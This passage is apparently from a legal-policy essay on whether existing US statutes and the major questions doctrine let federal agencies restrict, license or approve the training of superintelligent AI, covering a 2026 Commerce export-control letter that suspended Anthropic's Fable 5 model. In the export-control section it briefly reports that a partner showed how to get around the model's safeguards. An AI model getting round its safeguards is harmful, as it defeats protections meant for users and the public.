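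The Fifth Circuit had reasoned similarly about immigration. In 2014 the Obama administration announced DAPA, a programme for unlawfully present parents of citizens and permanent residents. About 4.3 million people could have qualified to stay temporarily and work. The administration described the programme as a choice about whom to deport first. In 2015 the court said it went further than leaving people alone, because it would declare them lawfully present and make them eligible for work permits and some public benefits. The court doubted that Congress would have left a policy decision of such economic and political magnitude to an agency. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2016, which left the ruling in place but set no national precedent.

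### Student loans and telephone rates

The Supreme Court has rejected the idea that the major questions doctrine covers only burdens. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it applied the doctrine to an Education Department plan to cancel up to $10,000 of student debt for borrowers below an income limit, and up to $20,000 for those who had received federal grants for students from poorer families. The plan took nothing from the borrowers and ordered nobody to do anything. The department relied on a 2003 law that let it "waive or modify" aid rules in wars and national emergencies, and it cited the COVID-19 pandemic.

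Roberts read "modify" to mean modest changes, and found that the department had in effect written a new programme. He rejected the government's argument that the major questions doctrine should not apply to benefits. He cited *King v. Burwell* (2015), in which the Court refused to presume that Congress had left a question of deep economic and political significance about health insurance tax credits to the tax authorities. He thought concerns about the separation of powers should still apply when the government gives money away, since control of spending is one of Congress's most important powers.

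Gorsuch joined that opinion in full, so his concern for liberty evidently does not limit the doctrine to restrictions on private conduct. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also joined it, and illustrated her view of the doctrine with an example. A parent gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun, and she takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The parent could rightly say that the instruction did not cover the trip. The babysitter exceeded her instructions by being too generous with someone else's money, even though she restricted no one.

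A defender of the Commerce order would answer that Roberts relied on Congress's control of spending, and an order that lets a company train a system with its own funds spends no public money. This is a fair distinction, but it does not explain *MCI v. AT&T*, in which the FCC excused every long-distance company except AT&T from a filing duty that Congress had imposed. That deregulation cost the government nothing, yet Scalia, writing for five Justices, thought it highly unlikely that Congress would have left an agency to decide whether an industry should be substantially free of rate regulation. Six years later, the Court blocked the tobacco rules in one of the doctrine's founding decisions, and it drew on *MCI*, a ruling against a permission, by comparing the two cases directly.

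### Repealing federal rules and overriding state ones

An agency that repeals its own regulation is in a better position than the FCC was in *MCI*, because the agency wrote the rule it is lifting. Judges can still review the repeal, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts without adequate reasons. But an agency that loses on that ground can usually try again with a better explanation, without waiting for Congress.

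On 30 June 2026 Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the export controls on its models, and Lutnick said his officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce was removing a restriction it had imposed 18 days earlier, although the word "approve" makes this sound like a licence for a frontier model. If Commerce had the power to impose the restriction, it almost certainly had the power to remove it, and if it did not have the power to impose it, Anthropic never needed approval.

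The doctrine can defeat new rules in court, and administrations also use it as a legal reason to repeal old ones. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to look for regulations that were unlawful under a list of Supreme Court decisions that included *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*. That summer EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, arguing in part that Congress had not clearly given it power over climate change. The agency had made a similar argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* and lost.

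The doctrine works differently when the government tries to remove restrictions that a state has imposed. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a national AI policy in place of 50 sets of state rules. The order did not itself invalidate any state law but directed agencies to find ways to do so (Mondaq, 2026). *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) lists the steps, which include a Justice Department task force to sue states, an FCC proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models, and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the strategy as an attempt to achieve national uniformity through executive action instead of legislation.

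The FCC had already opened an inquiry in September 2025 into state and local rules that slow the building of telephone and internet lines, and asked whether it should eventually look at state limits on AI in the same way. It relied on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it override state rules that effectively prevent companies from providing telecommunications service. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, objected. According to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026), they wrote that the FCC had never before claimed that Section 253 covered state oversight of decisions made by software, and that this reading would let it regulate the whole economy, "from self-driving cars to the practice of law". They wanted Congress to decide whether to override state laws, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Bipartisan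 AGs Urge FCC To Refrain From Preempting State AI Laws* (2026).

The novelty and breadth of the claim are the same features that troubled Roberts in *West Virginia*. Industry groups replied that the proposal was narrower than the attorneys general feared. One of them, INCOMPAS, wanted the FCC to consider state laws that limit the use of AI to manage networks, prevent fraud or automate permits, and stressed that the FCC would not be regulating AI models in general. Such a rule would be easier to defend, but it would not help a company escape a state ban on training superintelligence. Cole (2026) reports in *FCC Floats Rules To Preempt States On Wireline Approvals* that the proposal the FCC issued in June 2026 concerned state and local reviews of wireline construction.

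An older case, *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), is at least as great an obstacle for the FCC. When the agency repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, it also barred states from adopting their own. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal but struck down the bar on state rules, holding that the FCC cannot override state law where it has no authority to regulate. To override state AI laws, the FCC would therefore have to claim authority to regulate AI companies, and that claim would invite a major questions challenge.

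The FTC has run into the same difficulty. It argues that a state law against biased AI decisions may force a company to deceive its customers, which the FTC Act prohibits. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) sought comments on a proposed policy statement describing such a law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Moriarty found the statement's argument for overriding the states weak, but its theory of the FTC's own power over AI models fairly aggressive. Before the statement appeared, Jung (2026) had predicted trouble in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, because courts presume that federal law does not displace state law unless Congress clearly meant it to, and Congress deliberately wrote the FTC Act in general terms. A state could win on that presumption without mentioning the major questions doctrine.

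Trump's order also makes about $21 billion in remaining federal broadband funds depend on states not keeping AI laws that the administration considers onerous. Brian McGrail, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, argues that this should trigger the major questions doctrine because the broadband statute never mentions AI and the administration is claiming a novel authority over an important subject, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026). He may not need the doctrine, since a statute about connecting homes to the internet is a poor basis for controlling state AI policy on any ordinary reading.

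Congress's record strengthens all of these objections. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a bill, and an attempt to put the moratorium into a defence bill also failed. The Court treated the defeat of carbon-trading bills as evidence against EPA, and these defeats are more direct evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, still maintained in late November 2026 that no President or agency can erase them.

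If a state banned superintelligence, the major questions doctrine would apply most strongly to a federal agency that tried to override the ban, because the agency would be intruding on state law, claiming a new power and doing what Congress had refused to do. But a ruling against the agency would protect only people in states with such a ban, and a company could move its training run elsewhere.

### The Commerce order before and after Congress acts

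In each case where a court struck down a federal permission, the agency had set aside a rule that Congress had made. The Atomic Energy Act forbids people to possess the materials in spent fuel without a licence. Federal statutes required borrowers to repay their loans and telephone companies to file their rates, and immigration law made the DAPA parents deportable. When a court struck down the permission, the statutory duty or prohibition still applied.

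The hypothetical Commerce order has no such statute. Congress has not forbidden anyone to train superintelligence, so the rule that the Secretary lifts must have come from an agency, perhaps Commerce itself, acting under an older law. A challenger would argue that the older law does not clearly authorize Commerce to make a decision as large as permitting superintelligence, but forbidding it is just as large a decision. If the challenger wins, the company can use the same reasoning to attack the rule, and if the rule is struck down, the company needs no permission. If the older law does clearly give Commerce power over the subject, Commerce can probably make exceptions to its own rule.

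The challenger could avoid this problem only if an existing statute clearly required the agency to forbid the training and gave it no power to make exceptions. A law that tells an agency to ban certain dangerous products might do this for a danger Congress had in mind, but it is much less likely to do so for AI. The argument for a vote is therefore weak until Congress legislates, however important the question is.

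If Congress banned superintelligence, an agency that allowed it would be contradicting the statute, and a judge might not need the major questions doctrine to stop it. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Food and Drug Administration could not approve two cosmetic dyes because a statute barred colour additives found to cause cancer in animals. The agency had estimated the lifetime risk from one of them at one in 19 billion. The court accepted that the risk was trivial, but held that the statute had no exception for trivial risks. A flat ban on superintelligence would leave the Secretary just as little room, even if his experts were sure that a particular system was safe. He might still decline to enforce the ban. The Justice Department has claimed sole control over such choices in a suit about unpermitted gas turbines at an xAI data centre, according to Vladeck's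 *234. DOJ, Citizen Suits, and the xAI Litigation*.

The doctrine would matter more if the ban included a loosely worded power to waive or modify it. The Secretary would defend clearing one company's project as a waiver. A challenger would cite *Nebraska* and *MCI*, in which the Supreme Court held that similar words did not authorize a change that defeated the statute's main purpose, and would have a good chance of winning. The company could no longer answer that the prohibition lacked clear authority, because Congress itself would have enacted it.

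The outcome under a licensing law would be harder to predict. If Congress set up a regulator to license advanced models and said nothing about superintelligence, the regulator could argue that approving a very advanced model was the job Congress gave it. The *Bullcreek* court read the Commission's licensing power over nuclear materials similarly. A challenger would reply, as Ho did about nuclear waste, that power to license a technology does not extend to every use of it, and that Congress would have said so plainly if it meant to include the most consequential use. Under *West Virginia*, the result would depend on how clearly the licensing law covered such systems. The two former FCC officials feared that a new AI agency would lose cases like this when it tried to restrain companies, but it could also lose one when it tried to let a company go ahead.

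## The case that existing statutes already give the executive branch the power

Defenders of executive power argue that Congress's broad laws on defence production, exports, atomic energy and unfair trade practices already let the executive branch review, restrict or clear an advanced AI system. The argument for a congressional vote depends on the opposite claim, that no existing statute clearly gives an agency power over superintelligence.

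The best version of this argument is that Congress deliberately chooses broad words, such as "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", when it wants the President to deal with dangers that nobody can predict. *Loper Bright* left room for such express grants of discretion, and Kagan defended broad wording in her *West Virginia* dissent. Some of the statutes are recent. In 2018 Congress told the executive branch to identify and control "emerging" technologies, a word that legislators must have expected to cover things they could not yet name.

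However, the statutes grant different powers, so a court would have to examine each law separately. An official who may demand information about a system cannot necessarily stop it, and one who may stop its export cannot necessarily approve its construction.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the military could get what it needed from civilian industry. It lets the President require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defence requires. He can also lend money and buy goods to expand production. Another provision lets him require reports and inspect records, and expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

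President Biden used the power to require reports in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. He told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Companies had to report how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights, and how it performed when testers tried to make it behave dangerously. Biden tied the reporting requirement to the Act by describing its aim as the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

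House Republicans held a hearing on the order in March 2024 under the title "White House Overreach on AI". Critics argued that the Act exists to get goods produced, and the government was not ordering anything from the AI companies. They said the reporting power is meant to help enforce and administer the Act, while Biden wanted ongoing safety reports, which looked more like regulation. Defenders replied that Commerce had long used the same provision to make companies answer supply-chain surveys, and that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.

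Each side had a point, since a survey of which companies can build very large models, and how securely they keep them, is close to the industry studies Congress had in mind, while an open-ended duty to report safety test results is further from them. No court settled the matter, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and Commerce never finished the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's own June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's.

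Even on Biden's reading, companies only had to tell the government about a model and did not need anyone's approval to train or release it.

The power to allocate materials might go further, since a President could try to steer chips away from a project he feared or towards one he favoured. But the Act forbids him to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. Those conditions concern shortages, so a President who diverted chips because he considered superintelligence dangerous would be using a supply law to regulate safety, and a challenger would compare him to EPA in the power-plant case.

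The Act comes closest to granting permission in its liability shield. A company that complies with an order under the Act is not liable for damages or penalties that result from its compliance, and the Supreme Court described this as a defence for contractors in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). If the President placed a priority order for a superintelligent system, the builder could use the shield against lawsuits, which might encourage a nervous company to accept the order. But the shield would probably not override a later statute that specifically banned such systems, because judges usually give effect to the newer and more specific law. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it.

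### Export controls and the Fable 5 shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a stronger candidate. It directs the President to control exports that matter to national security, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so mainly by requiring licences, so the power to permit exports is explicit. Commerce approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. A former White House official quoted in the article doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the national security risks, but he did not dispute that it could grant the licences.

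Under the Act, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. BIS can also send a single company a letter informing it that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. Just Security reports that Commerce has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

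Lutnick's letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 was an is-informed letter. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls it the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after a government demand, and probably after an earlier request. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get around the model's safeguards, that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

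The letter did not demand a complete shutdown, but Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign nationals, including some of its own employees, from its other users.

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models would reach such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

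The law firm considers both uses novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting customers use software remotely is not an export. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, yet the letter required a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

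The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the user's experience. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not release it. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by training their own systems on the answers to enormous numbers of questions, a method known as distillation. But a skilled programmer can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export.

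Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He finds its legal theory "facially plausible" and strongest for model weights, which are the technology itself. He also suggests that some model answers could qualify as controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but it does not easily support a ban on all foreign use. To justify such a ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

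Congress's behaviour also counts against Commerce. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt, so passing this one is weak evidence by itself that existing law doesn't cover remote use. But together with the Bureau's old opinions, the vote makes it hard to argue that Congress had already clearly granted the power. A court that applied the major questions doctrine strictly would probably rule against Commerce, though judges may be more lenient where national security is involved.

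No court reached that point. Legion LegalTech, a software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Three days later Commerce let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions. Legion then dropped its case, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). Commerce and its opponents can therefore both use the same theory again.

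BIS took a legally safer approach in its next major rule, an interim rule issued on 16 November 2026 on foreign companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). It does not treat the rental itself as an export. Chips that cross a border are plainly exports, so Commerce can control remote use without having to argue about what "release" means.

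The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to control exports of chips and the most advanced model weights. The Trump administration had already stopped enforcing it.

Export law still gives Commerce no clear power over what an American company builds at home. A licence to send a superintelligent model to Canada would cover only the export. A company that trained the model in Texas, with American staff and without releasing it to foreigners, would not need an export licence. The 2018 Act does let the President control some activities of Americans beyond exports, but it ties these to listed dangers such as nuclear explosives and chemical or biological weapons. Commerce could claim that this power covers a system able to design such weapons, but the same reasoning would extend the power to a chemistry department able to design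 them.

Commerce does have practical leverage, because the leading laboratories employ many foreign researchers. If it placed export controls on the weights of a model in training, the company would need licences for foreign staff who worked with them, and refusing those licences could cripple the project. Granting them could look like approval of superintelligence, but legally Commerce would be deciding who may see the weights. A company that staffed the project with citizens and permanent residents could go ahead without asking Commerce.

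### The Atomic Energy Act and the FTC Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has language that would settle the argument if it applied to AI. It bans building, possessing or operating a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It also restricts data about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel, whether or not the government produced the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government relied on this restriction in *United States v. Progressive* to obtain an order that temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

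An AI model that worked out how to build a warhead might therefore produce restricted data, and the government could act against the people who shared it. The Act does not cover a model's other capabilities. In practice, it mainly affects AI through electricity, because technology companies want nuclear power for their data centres and the Commission licenses the reactors. Officials have helped Anthropic develop a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, but the company took part voluntarily. If the Commission claimed power to license superintelligence because it is as dangerous as a reactor, it would be asking judges to ignore the fact that the statute is about nuclear energy.

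The Federal Trade Commission Act, by contrast, applies to nearly every industry and does not require companies to get licenses. It prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress later defined an unfair practice as one likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

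The FTC has applied these words to AI products several times. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the company agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. The FTC could probably take similar action against a company that lied about the safety of a superintelligent system, and perhaps against one that released a system it knew to be dangerous.

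But the FTC works mainly by bringing cases over suspected violations. It has no general power to make companies seek approval first, and a decision not to sue doesn't bind its next chair. If it tried to create a licensing system by rule, a court would probably be sceptical. In *Ryan LLC v. FTC* (2024), a federal judge in Texas set aside the FTC's ban on most agreements that stop workers from joining competitors, holding that the agency lacked the power to issue it. That case concerned unfair competition, where the FTC's rulemaking power is less explicit, but a licensing rule for AI would be a much bolder step.

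### Licensing frontier models under existing law

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined whether the government could require approval before a company trains or releases a dangerous model. They concluded that Congress would have to pass new legislation first, because of the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law. They think emergency powers may be enough to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but approval is meant to prevent the emergency, so it would have to begin long before one existed.

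Their finding deserves weight partly because they describe approval regulation as sound policy, so they would have good reason to point to an existing statute if they thought one was enough. They also expect courts to accept such regulation if Congress enacts it, even if the First Amendment protects AI models.

Their examples also support them. They compare AI licensing to the approval of aircraft by the Federal Aviation Administration, of drugs by the Food and Drug Administration, and of reactors by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In each case Congress made the activity unlawful without approval and named the agency that would grant it. None of the candidate statutes does this for AI models.

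New legislation would not solve every problem that Mark and Scher foresee. They warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for a technology that changes so quickly. An is-informed letter avoids that delay, which helps explain why Commerce used one in June 2026, nine months after they wrote. The letter does not refute them, because it temporarily restricted two models and did not create a general licensing system.

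### The voluntary review of frontier models

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump established the review system that the government now uses. Some of his advisers had wanted stricter oversight. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but the industry and some in the White House resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

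Executive Order 14409 instead asks companies to submit their models voluntarily. The government uses a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days (90 in an earlier draft) before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

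Trump opens the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) by claiming authority from "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", without naming a statute there. He hardly needs one for a voluntary testing programme, because a President can tell his agencies to set one up, and companies can choose to take part, as long as the agencies have the money and staff. The director's decision that a model is "covered" does not by itself impose a legal duty on the model's developer.

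The order states in Section 3(c) that it does not create mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the same section nevertheless builds what a mandatory system would need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. The test does meet the technical need, but Congress would still have to attach a legal consequence to failing it.

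Critics think the administration has informally imposed an approval requirement. On 26 June, when the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto involuntary approval system. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, whose release the company had limited at the government's request. Conner objects that officials are controlling releases without explicit authority from Congress, and that a President could secretly favour one company or political party over another.

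The administration disputes this description. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews. In the same story, two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models.

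Both accounts can be correct. The approval had no legal effect because no law had forbidden the release, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models for more than two weeks.

A company that felt threatened might have a constitutional claim, though OpenAI did not sue. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of government action to coerce private parties into suppressing speech. A developer could invoke that ruling if courts decided that releasing a model is a form of speech.

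The secrecy makes any challenge harder. The administration finished its unpublished framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued, accusing the administration of failing to hand over information about a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). If the watchdog wins, the public may learn which models the system covers and how officials choose trusted partners, but the ruling would not by itself decide whether the system is lawful.

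It is also unclear which agency would make the decisions. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observes that the order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role in developing the tests, yet Commerce restricted Anthropic's models before the testing process could have started. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no authority to restrict the models it tests. The officials who know most about a model may therefore be unable to restrict it, leaving that decision to officials who rely on an export law.

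The government's power as a customer is on firmer legal ground. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. One federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. But a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit later ruled that the Pentagon was justified on national security grounds in excluding the models from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

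Even if that ruling stands, it only lets the Pentagon decide what it will buy and what its suppliers may use, not approve or forbid a model that a company builds for other customers.

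## Emergencies, foreign affairs and national security

Defenders of executive power also argue that courts should not insist on clear authorization when the President acts to protect the country. Under that approach, a judge would read the export law like any other statute and ask only whether its words cover what the President did.

Justice Kavanaugh supports the major questions doctrine in domestic cases but has argued that it has no role in "national security or foreign policy contexts". He wrote this in a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), in which the Court upheld a telephone and internet subsidy programme against a nondelegation challenge. He developed the point in his dissent in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the tariff case.

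*West Virginia* based the major questions doctrine on the separation of powers and a practical understanding of what Congress intends, and Kavanaugh thinks both reasons are weak in foreign affairs. The Court has long let Congress delegate more broadly in foreign affairs than in domestic ones. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), it upheld a law that let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. Kavanaugh also argues that Congress knows it cannot foresee foreign threats, so when it gives the President broad powers against them, it probably intends those powers to be broad.

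He also relies on two precedents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The law did not mention detention, but in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) the government persuaded the Court that it allowed the military to detain an American citizen who had taken up arms with the Taliban. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages, though it acknowledged that no statute specifically authorized this. Kavanaugh believes both cases would almost certainly have come out the other way if the Court had required clear authorization.

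### The tariff case

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of transaction, including imports and exports, involving property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. Presidents have used the Act more than 70 times, including against threats from Iran, North Korea and al Qaeda.

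In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs under the Act, which no President had done before. He began with 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China, then added at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued and won in the lower courts, which let the government keep collecting the tariffs during the appeals. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*.

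On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Trump. Roberts wrote for the majority that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The government could not name any other statute in which "regulate" includes taxing, and the eight verbs alongside it in the Act concern controlling transactions, not raising money. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined this part of the opinion.

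Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in also relying on the major questions doctrine. Roberts pointed out that when Congress had let Presidents set tariffs before, it had said so explicitly and capped the rate, limited the duration or required an investigation first. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary reading of the Act was enough. By her count, the Act's nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction make 99 possible actions, and apart from regulating imports, none of them raises revenue.

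Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He thought the authorization was clear because a court had held in 1975 that the same words in an earlier statute authorized a tariff President Nixon imposed, and Congress reused those words two years later. Even if the words had been unclear, he would have upheld the tariffs because the case concerned foreign affairs.

### What the plurality opinion binds

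The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the parts of Roberts's opinion that six Justices joined are binding precedent, but the rest, including his use of the major questions doctrine, is not. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no reasoning has five votes, lower courts look for the narrowest ground that supports the result. Kavanaugh doubted that this rule would make the plurality's view of the doctrine binding. He counted six Justices, his three and Kagan's three, who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, and called the question at least open.

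His count is correct, but it is less reassuring for Presidents than it seems. Kagan's group does not apply the doctrine in any field, yet it voted against the tariffs. A President who relied on a vague security law would need two votes from outside Kavanaugh's group, and could again lose six to three without any majority deciding whether the doctrine covers foreign affairs.

*West Virginia* is still precedent. Six Justices joined that opinion, the tariff case did not overrule it, and Kavanaugh stressed that he remains a strong proponent of the major questions doctrine. A judge reviewing a domestic licensing order must still apply it. Law professor Ronald Levin, writing in The Regulatory Review, expects the doctrine to survive but to matter less than once seemed likely. He notes that Barrett now describes it as ordinary interpretation, and calls her support "nominal at best". That may go too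 far, since she also wrote that a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy choices itself. But she accepts less explicit evidence of authorization than Gorsuch would, which could help a President relying on a statute that comes close to covering AI.

### Emergencies

Roberts saw no reason to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine, and the Court had already refused to do so in the student loan case. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies under the Act are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. The government had also claimed that courts could not review a President's declaration. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the President can veto.

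These concerns apply to AI. A President could have declared an emergency over Chinese progress in AI at almost any time in the past few years, and could renew it every year with some justification. Gorsuch added that a private employer can withdraw an agent's authority, but a President will usually veto a bill that takes power from him. If a court read an old security law to let the President approve superintelligence, a simple majority in Congress could not reverse that reading over his veto.

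The government had also argued that courts should read vague words broadly when a statute addresses the very largest problems. Roberts replied that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine". A statute may address an enormous problem without giving the President every power that might help to solve it. This reasoning is not binding, but it is a good answer to the argument that superintelligence is so dangerous, or so valuable, that Congress must have wanted the President to handle it under whatever security law is available.

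### Foreign affairs

Roberts was more cautious about foreign affairs. He accepted that the President has some independent powers there and that Congress often means to give him flexibility. But the government had conceded that the President has no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so Roberts did not have to decide how the doctrine works when the President has some independent power.

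Gorsuch proposed a test for that situation. The doctrine would not apply when the President uses only powers the Constitution gives him directly. It might apply less strictly where his powers overlap with Congress's, as they do over the armed forces. It would apply in full where all his authority comes from a statute, even if the subject is foreign affairs.

Both Justices cited *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2024), by the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith. Gorsuch relied on their argument that the supposed foreign affairs exception to the nondelegation doctrine is really a narrower rule for statutes connected with the President's own powers, and that IEEPA has no obvious connection of that kind. Kavanaugh relied on their argument that if the major questions doctrine is a guess about what Congress meant, it should matter less in foreign affairs,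 where Congress usually writes broadly and Presidents have long acted on broad wording. The Justices therefore disagree partly about what the major questions doctrine is for. If it protects Congress's constitutional role, the source of the President's power is crucial, but if it is a guide to Congress's intentions, the statute's subject and history matter more.

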